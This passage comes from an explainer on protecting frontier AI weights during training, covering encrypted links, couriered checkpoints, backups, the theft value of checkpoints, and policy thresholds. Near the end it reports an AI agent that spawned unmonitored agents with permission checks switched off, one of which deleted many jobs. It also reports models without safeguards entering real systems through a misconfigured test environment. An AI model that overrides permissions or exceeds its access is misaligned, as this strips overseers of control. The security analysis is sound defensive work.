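The wider SL5 Network, which carries no protected weights, may use long-distance links if all traffic passes through at least two encryptors in series from different suppliers. This follows the US National Security Agency's (NSA) Rule of Two. Each encryptor must be validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. The NSA also certifies stronger "Type 1" encryptors, but only governments and their contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open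 whether FIPS-validated encryptors are enough against a state.

They acknowledge that distributed training "may prove infeasible" under the enclave rules. They also ask for evidence on whether several encryptors in series could make a long-distance link safe enough, and say that such evidence could change the requirements.

### One drive a day

The draft suggests a way to continue training across sites, though Thiergart and colleagues call it speculative. In reinforcement learning, the sites could train separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

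A courier can carry plenty of data. Delivering 2 TB a day is equivalent to a steady connection of

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{86{,}400 \text{ s}} \approx 185 \text{ Mbit/s,}$$

about 7,400 times the 25 kbit/s cap. Larger drives would raise this further at little cost.

The difficulty is that the drives arrive rarely. With ten-second steps, pretraining takes 8,640 steps a day, which is 288 times the usual interval of 30 steps and 17 times the longest interval in the table. An exchange every 30 steps would need a new drive every five minutes. Even one every 500 steps would need 17 drives a day in each direction, and each would arrive hours out of date after copying, checks and the journey. In its tests, Google let the sites continue for only two steps during an exchange.

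Making each step larger doesn't solve this. If every step used ten times as much text and took 100 seconds, the run would still complete 864 steps a day, each covering 640 million tokens. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, but their models were far smaller. Daily merging during pretraining therefore looks unrealistic on current evidence.

Reinforcement learning is more promising than pretraining because its updates are less frequent. At one update every ten minutes, each site would make 144 updates between daily exchanges, and small DiLoCo tests have gone as long as 500 steps between exchanges. Its learning rates are also much lower, so the sites should drift apart more slowly. Each site would need its own trainers and rollout workers so that the workers could get fresh weights locally. This seems worth testing on a large model, particularly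 because it would show whether a developer could use two sites without a high-bandwidth connection between them.

The daily drive would still conflict with RAND's example limits for SL5, since 2 TB a day is 60 TB a month, 1,200 times the 50 GB allowed. A complete copy of the model would travel by road every day, even if a developer could argue that a drive moving between two enclaves never leaves the isolated network.

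### Encrypted links or physical separation

The argument for a link between sites is that good encryption is hard to break. With two encryptors in series, the inner one handles readable data, but everything it sends out passes through the outer one, which receives only encrypted data. An attacker on the fibre has to defeat both, plus a third layer if the accelerators encrypt the data themselves. If an attacker had a 5% chance of defeating each encryptor, independently, the chance of defeating both would be 0.25%.

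That calculation is too optimistic, because two suppliers may use the same chip or software library, and the same administrators may configure both devices. A 1% chance of a shared weakness would raise the total to about 1.2% and account for nearly all of it. The figures are invented, but they show why using different suppliers helps only if the keys and administrators are also separate.

Keeping the enclaves separate protects the weights even if the encryption fails. Without a high-bandwidth link between them, an attacker inside is still limited by the outbound cap. A permanent 53 Gbit/s link, sized for DiLoCo, could carry the whole model out in five minutes. The encryptors make that data unreadable to outsiders, but they don't distinguish ordinary updates from weights that a compromised trainer sends to a compromised machine at the other site.

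| What has to hold | Encrypted link | Drive carried by courier |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Machines at both ends must be trustworthy, because they handle readable weights and decide what to send | The machines that write and read the drive must be trustworthy, and must reject harmful files |
| Keys | Each encryptor needs its own keys, which nobody can copy | The key must never travel with the drive, and only attested accelerators may get it |
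| People | Nobody may control both encryptors at a site | Couriers need not be fully trusted if the drive is encrypted, but the staff who pack and receive it do |
| If it fails | The attacker may read everything sent until someone notices | The attacker gets the contents of one drive |
| Delay | Milliseconds | Hours |

Couriers don't remove the need for secure machines and keys. Their main advantage is that people can inspect and count each transfer, whereas an eavesdropper can record a network link for months unnoticed. An attacker who later steals the keys can read those recordings. Old weights lose value as newer models appear, so the recordings are most useful to an attacker who expects to get the keys soon.

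A compromise is to send the weights over the link and the keys by courier. A year of daily 32-byte keys comes to about 12 KB, which staff can load into the encryptors by hand. An attacker who recorded the traffic could then decrypt it only by also stealing keys that never crossed a network, though the endpoints would remain the weak point.

Encryptors can also interrupt training, because a fail-closed encryptor stops all traffic when it breaks so that nothing leaves unprotected. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to provide backups for such devices. Under synchronous training, a failed encryptor would halt every site, while sites using DiLoCo could keep training for a while. Besides saving bandwidth, local-update methods such as DiLoCo are therefore safer to combine with strict encryption.

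For an SL4 run, a link over dedicated fibre with end-to-end encryption, paired encryptors and hand-carried keys seems defensible if one site can't supply the power. Such a link is harder to accept at SL5, because the developer would have to rely on encryption against the states most likely to know of flaws nobody else has found. A second site also doubles the number of buildings where an attacker could find a complete copy.

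### Backups in another place

A developer that trains at one site could lose every checkpoint in a fire or flood, so it needs a copy of the training state elsewhere. Sending the 12 TB checkpoint over a network once a day would take 1.1 Gbit/s, about 44,000 times the example cap. A courier can instead carry an encrypted checkpoint on a single large flash drive. The slower delivery doesn't matter, since nobody needs the backup unless the main site is lost.

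Weekly trips are probably enough. If the site were lost, the run would lose half a day of training on average with daily backups and three and a half days with weekly ones. If the chance of losing the site during the 75-day run is one in a thousand, the extra three days add about four minutes to the expected loss. Weekly backups also need about 11 trips instead of 75, so there are fewer chances for a drive to go missing.

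The backup site needs only a guarded vault, not accelerators or readable weights. Another hardware security module that can unwrap the checkpoint's key must also survive the disaster, or the stored drive will be useless. That module should be in a third place, so that a thief who breaks into the vault finds no key there. The key service can apply its usual rules for releasing and destroying keys.

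A second training site also serves as a backup, with almost nothing to restore after a disaster. But it keeps readable weights on thousands of machines all the time. A backup kept in a vault exposes the weights far less, so disaster recovery alone is a poor reason to train at two sites.

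## How much protection unfinished and unreleased models need

The controls described so far burden a developer about as much for a checkpoint from the second week of training as for the finished model, though a thief would value the finished model far more. If early checkpoints are worth little, the developer could guard them less strictly and give researchers more freedom for much of the run.

In the trillion-weight example, 75 days of pretraining teach the model to predict text. Assume 30 days of reinforcement learning follow, then safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Finally, the developer picks a version to release. Real runs mix these phases, but this order is typical.

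### What a thief gains at each stage

| Stolen copy | What it can do at once | Work left for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint from day 15 | Continue a text, with large gaps in knowledge | Sixty more days of pretraining on a similar cluster, then all later training |
| Finished pretrained model | Continue a text, with most of the final model's knowledge | Teaching it to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning for harder skills |
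| Reinforcement learning snapshot from day 20 of 30 | Much of what the final model can do in coding and other trained tasks | Little |
| Safety-trained release candidate | Everything the released model can do | Removing the refusals |
| Unreleased internal model | Whatever the company's own staff use it for | Often little |

Pretraining checkpoints gain value quickly at first and slowly later. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the results of many training runs. In their fit, the part of the loss caused by limited training data shrinks with the number of tokens $D$ as

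$$\text{excess loss} \propto D^{-0.28}.$$

On day 15, the example model has been trained on a fifth of its text, so this excess is $5^{0.28} \approx 1.57$ times its final size. On day 60 it is only 1.06 times its final size. The fit comes from much smaller models, in runs that lowered the learning rate towards the end, and a thief would have to lower it too to get the same result. Even so, a thief who takes the weights on day 60 gets something close to the finished pretrained model.

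A finished pretrained model may be more valuable than anything its developer sells. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that developers would distill a large base model into cheaper models for customers and never release the base model itself, because serving it would be uneconomical and competitors might distill it. Someone who stole the base model could also distill it.

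Snapshots from reinforcement learning are hard to call unfinished. The example run produces 144 versions a day, each very close to the one before, and any version from the run's last week would probably be almost as useful to a thief as the final one.

A developer's internal models can be stronger than any it has released. Anthropic uses an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, the company's most capable model available to outsiders at the time. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release.

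*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the capabilities of unfinished and unreleased models may be especially hard to assess, which makes it hard to judge the harm if someone stole them. Rivals also have a motive to steal these models, because they can't send them requests and distill them as they could a public model. rud.is reports a similar argument from Anthropic, that theft becomes relatively more attractive as companies close off the legitimate ways to extract a model's abilities.

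### Stolen models and their refusals

A model that has had no safety training has no refusals for a thief to remove. A pretrained model isn't very helpful, but a thief can fine-tune it to follow instructions without training it to refuse any. This doesn't necessarily make early copies more dangerous than the release candidate, or mean that the release candidate needs less protection.

Refusals offer little protection once someone has the weights. Shah and colleagues say that a thief can easily remove current safeguards by fine-tuning the model. They cite evidence that fine-tuning forms a shallow wrapper around abilities the model already had, and that refusal training works mostly by changing the first few tokens of an answer. Safety training makes a thief do some extra work, but it doesn't justify a lower security level at any stage.

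Many safeguards aren't in the weights. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only by invitation, have identical weights, according to rud.is. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without any classifiers. Releasing a model through a guarded service therefore doesn't make its weights less sensitive.

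Developers also run models without safeguards on purpose, to find out what they can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models ran without their cyber safeguards and got into real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment. If a developer trains non-refusing weights for such tests, it should protect them as strictly as the release candidate and delete them when the tests end.

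### Whether to protect finished weights first

Shah and colleagues, in their paper on Google DeepMind's safety plan, think post-trained weights are the most likely immediate target, though in principle they want protection at every stage. Prioritizing post-trained weights makes sense if thieves want a model that works straight away and security staff can't do everything at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that finished weights represent the whole training investment.

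The priority claim holds best for criminals, who have no use for a half-trained model because they lack the thousands of accelerators needed to finish it. A state or a large rival might have them. There is also little evidence about what thieves prefer, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented weight thefts as of December 2025. The claim is a reasonable judgement about motives, but it applies less well at SL4 and SL5, where states are the main worry.

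Jain and colleagues, who built CloakLM, treat weights as less exposed during training than once they are finished, partly because weights in training stay on a few tightly managed clusters. Finished weights do sit unchanged for long periods on rented machines in many places, but checkpoints can also remain after the training run ends. Upstage seems to have kept most of the 523 checkpoints it saved.

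Training clusters may also be less tightly managed than the argument assumes. rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started others with permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring them, and the company found out only because one deleted a large number of jobs. No weights leaked, but an intruder on that cluster might have gone unnoticed too. Anthropic also expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

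The opposite view is that unfinished and unreleased models need the same protection as released ones from the start. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring official approval before developers train a powerful model, notes that a thief can take a trained model before anyone has put it to use. Thiergart and colleagues, who put training inside the weight enclave, expect the best models to be most valuable for the company's own research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

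The best argument for protecting unfinished models as strongly as finished ones is that a security level applies to machines and people more than to files. An attacker who gets into a poorly guarded cluster on day 10 can stay there and copy the model on day 75. To raise the level halfway through training, the developer would have to reinstall the hosts, replace every credential, and check for intruders and altered hardware while 16,384 accelerators sit idle. An early full checkpoint can also help an eavesdropper work out later weights from recorded gradients.

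The developer should therefore protect the whole run at the level its finished model will need. Within that boundary, it can keep some checkpoints for an hour and others for a year, and limit who can read each one. It can still follow Shah and colleagues' priority by giving most of its scarcest resource, careful human review, to the finished weights.

### What current rules attach protection to

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found commitments on weight security in 11 company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies differ in what triggers this protection. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, also differ on this.

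| Rule | What sets off the protection | What it covers before release |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | The model reaches a "critical capability level" | Further development as well as release |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | The company promises to maintain or improve its present protections; it recommends stronger ones to the whole industry at higher capability thresholds | Risk reports cover some models that staff already use |
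| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | The model reaches the "High" level | Safeguards before deployment at "High", and also during development at "Critical" |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter, 2025 | The developer signs the Code and has a model with systemic risk | The model's whole life, until the weights are public or the developer securely deletes them |
| SB 53 | A company with over $500 million in yearly revenue starts training a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations | Unreleased weights, but the company only has to publish how it secures them |

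Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links weight security to capability most clearly. It recommends a strengthened SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. The company requires adequate security before it will develop such a model further, while safeguards such as monitoring apply only to deployment.

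However, Google DeepMind does the full assessment before a new model's first external deployment. For later versions, it evaluates checkpoints for changes in capability when a post-training run ends. Pretraining checkpoints are covered only by a general promise to manage risk on various checkpoints "as appropriate".

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), risk reports cover public models and internal models whose risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports, including any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic decides that a model in internal use meets this threshold, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. An unused checkpoint triggers no report. The previous policy promised to reduce the company's own risks to acceptable levels whatever competitors did, but Anthropic now says it can't unilaterally follow its recommendations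 for the industry, which include roughly SL4 security for models that could replace its research staff.

The EU Code comes closest to equal protection from the start, and it directs signatories to consider a model's expected capabilities as well as its current ones. It exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can download. METR (2025) wrote an example company framework, based mainly on the Code, that lists encryption among the measures for unreleased weights. SB 53 names unreleased weights but sets no minimum level of protection for them. A theft is a reportable incident under the law only if it results in death or injury.

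At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

None of these rules sets a security level or a retention period for intermediate checkpoints. Capability-based rules can in principle cover an unfinished model, but only after someone has tested it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to strengthen weight security "if and when we observe evidence" that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. A model may be proficient for weeks before the company observes that evidence.

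### When a model crosses a threshold between tests

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't run evaluations constantly. The tests take expert time, and a raw pretraining checkpoint needs some fine-tuning before it can attempt most of them.

Suppose the developer tests the example model on the same set of dangerous tasks every 14 days, needs five days to analyse the results, and considers a score of 60% or higher dangerous. The model scores 32% on day 14, 40% on day 28, 48% on day 42 and 56% on day 56. If the trend continues, it reaches 60% on day 63. The next test, on day 70, gives 64%, and the developer learns this on day 75, the last day of pretraining. By then, the cluster has held a dangerous model for 12 days without the developer knowing.

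The usual remedy is a buffer. The developer acts at a lower score $A$, chosen so that it has time to react before the model reaches the dangerous score $C$:

$$A = C - g\,(I + r + U)$$

Here $g$ is the daily gain in points, $I$ the days between tests, $r$ the days needed to get results, and $U$ the days it takes to raise security. With $g = 0.57$ and a security upgrade that takes 30 days, the buffer is 0.57 × 49, or 28 points. The developer has to start upgrading security at 32%, a score the model reaches on day 14.

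Many upgrades take longer than 30 days. Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is ambitious because it assumes that the buildings and chips are ready. With $U$ = 180 days, the buffer is 114 points, more than the whole scale. No test during a 75-day run could give enough warning, so the developer has to choose the level before training starts.

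Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work on the same principle: they are meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may also test more often when progress speeds up. But choosing a good buffer is difficult. In 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer its policy then required, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. It had also found that testing every three months led to rushed work, so it lengthened the interval to six months, which gave models more time to cross a threshold unnoticed.

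Progress can also be sudden. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. By August, according to Axios, the company had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains. A buffer based on the average pace of progress would have been too small for Mythos Preview, and no buffer works if the tests have stopped measuring progress.

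The forecast also has to account for later training. If reinforcement learning will add 15 points, a pretrained model that scores 45% is already dangerous in the hands of a thief who can do that training. In the example, the model becomes dangerous in this way around day 37, 26 days earlier than the raw scores indicate. The forecast should therefore be for the fully trained model without refusals. It can draw on the previous model's scores, the planned amount of computing and smaller trial runs. A developer whose last model was close to a threshold should assume that a larger successor will cross it.

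### A retention scheme for the example run

Suppose the forecast is that the finished model will need SL4. Then the cluster, its storage and its staff meet SL4 from the first step, and every checkpoint stays encrypted inside the enclave or on an encrypted drive in the vault. The developer could handle the files as follows:

| Checkpoint | How many to keep, and for how long | Space | Who can read it |
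|---|---|---|---|
| Routine saves, every 19 minutes | The last three, for about an hour | 36 TB | The training job |
| Daily saves | Seven, for a week each | 84 TB | The training job, after two people approve going back |
| Evaluation copies, every two weeks, weights only | Two, for up to four weeks each | 4 TB | The evaluation team's approved programs |
| Weekly backups in the vault | The latest two | 24 TB | Nobody, unless the developer needs to recover the run |
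| Finished pretrained model | One, while the company still trains new versions from it | 12 TB | Approved training jobs |
| Release candidates, weights only | Up to three, until the company releases one | 6 TB | Safety testers, then the release team |
| Versions that don't refuse, weights only | One, until its test ends | 2 TB | The testers' approved programs |
| Internal model, weights only | One, with a review every three months | 2 TB | A service that returns only text to staff |

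Together they take 170 TB, or 0.25% of the 68,000 TB the pretraining run would produce if it kept everything. Snapshots from reinforcement learning follow the first two rows and reuse the same space. The last row matters because an internal model has no release date to prompt anyone to ask whether the company still needs it. If nobody can justify keeping the model at the review, the developer destroys the model's key.

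If engineers discover damage more than a week after it occurs, they may be able to restart from the older of the two vault drives, which is one to two weeks old. If the damage predates that copy, the run can restart only from an evaluation copy, which lacks the optimizer state. A cautious team might keep daily saves for two weeks, but this would add 84 TB and seven more complete copies for a thief to find.

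### What early protection costs

The clearest drawback of confidential computing is delay, as it would add roughly eight to ten days to the example run. A developer who switched it on only on day 45 would save five or six of those days, worth $2 million to $3 million in accelerator time if each accelerator costs $40,000 and lasts four years. For a company racing its competitors, the delay itself would probably matter more than the money. But raising protection mid-run would use up some of the saved time, and it wouldn't remove an intruder who had already got in undetected.

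The restrictions would burden researchers more than they would strain budgets. If every exploratory model had to run inside an enclave, small experiments that now take an afternoon might take a week. Google DeepMind recommends only its strengthened SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because higher security would slow innovation. It accepts substantial burdens only for models that can fully automate AI research.

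Developers can use the forecast to keep most of this work out of the enclave. A small experimental model trained from scratch can stay on ordinary research machines if nobody expects it to come near a threshold. But a small model distilled from the protected one may have much of its ability, so any model derived from the protected one should keep the same level of protection until tests show that it can have a lower one. Better tools would also let researchers do more without direct access to weights. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give them user-friendly tools of this kind, along with temporary permissions for the few tasks that need direct access.

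### Old checkpoints and copied methods

Protecting old checkpoints would be pointless if the public could soon download an equally capable model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably. In August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to apply less security when public models with weaker protection have similar capabilities.

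One biology test can't show that the models were equal overall, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found closed models more capable on average. Checkpoints also lose their value slowly compared with the length of a training run. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, a checkpoint from day 60 stays ahead of them for more than five months after the theft, provided the thief can finish its training. A checkpoint that has lost its value is usually useless to the developer too, so deleting it makes more sense than moving it to cheaper, less guarded storage, which saves a little money but leaves a copy that someone could steal.

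A series of old checkpoints may be worth more than any single one, because it records how the model changed. Full checkpoints contain the Adam optimizer's running averages, and often the run's settings and its position in the training data. Two checkpoints a few steps apart show roughly how large the updates were, and a long series shows when the developer changed the learning rate. A rival could also test each checkpoint on code, mathematics and various languages, and guess from the scores when the mix of training text changed.

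How much this would help is uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that training know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations, experimental systems and people's heads, and generally can't be isolated as a single file. Checkpoints don't contain the training text, the graded tasks from reinforcement learning or the record of failed experiments. A beginner would learn little from them, but an experienced team could use them to check its guesses about the method and avoid some expensive trial runs.

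Some of the developer's own researchers also want such a series, to study how abilities emerge during training. Copies of the weights alone would be enough for many of those studies and would reveal less. A series from a smaller model would be safer to hold because its weights are less dangerous, but if the developer trained that model with the same recipe, the series would reveal much the same method and should also stay inside the enclave.
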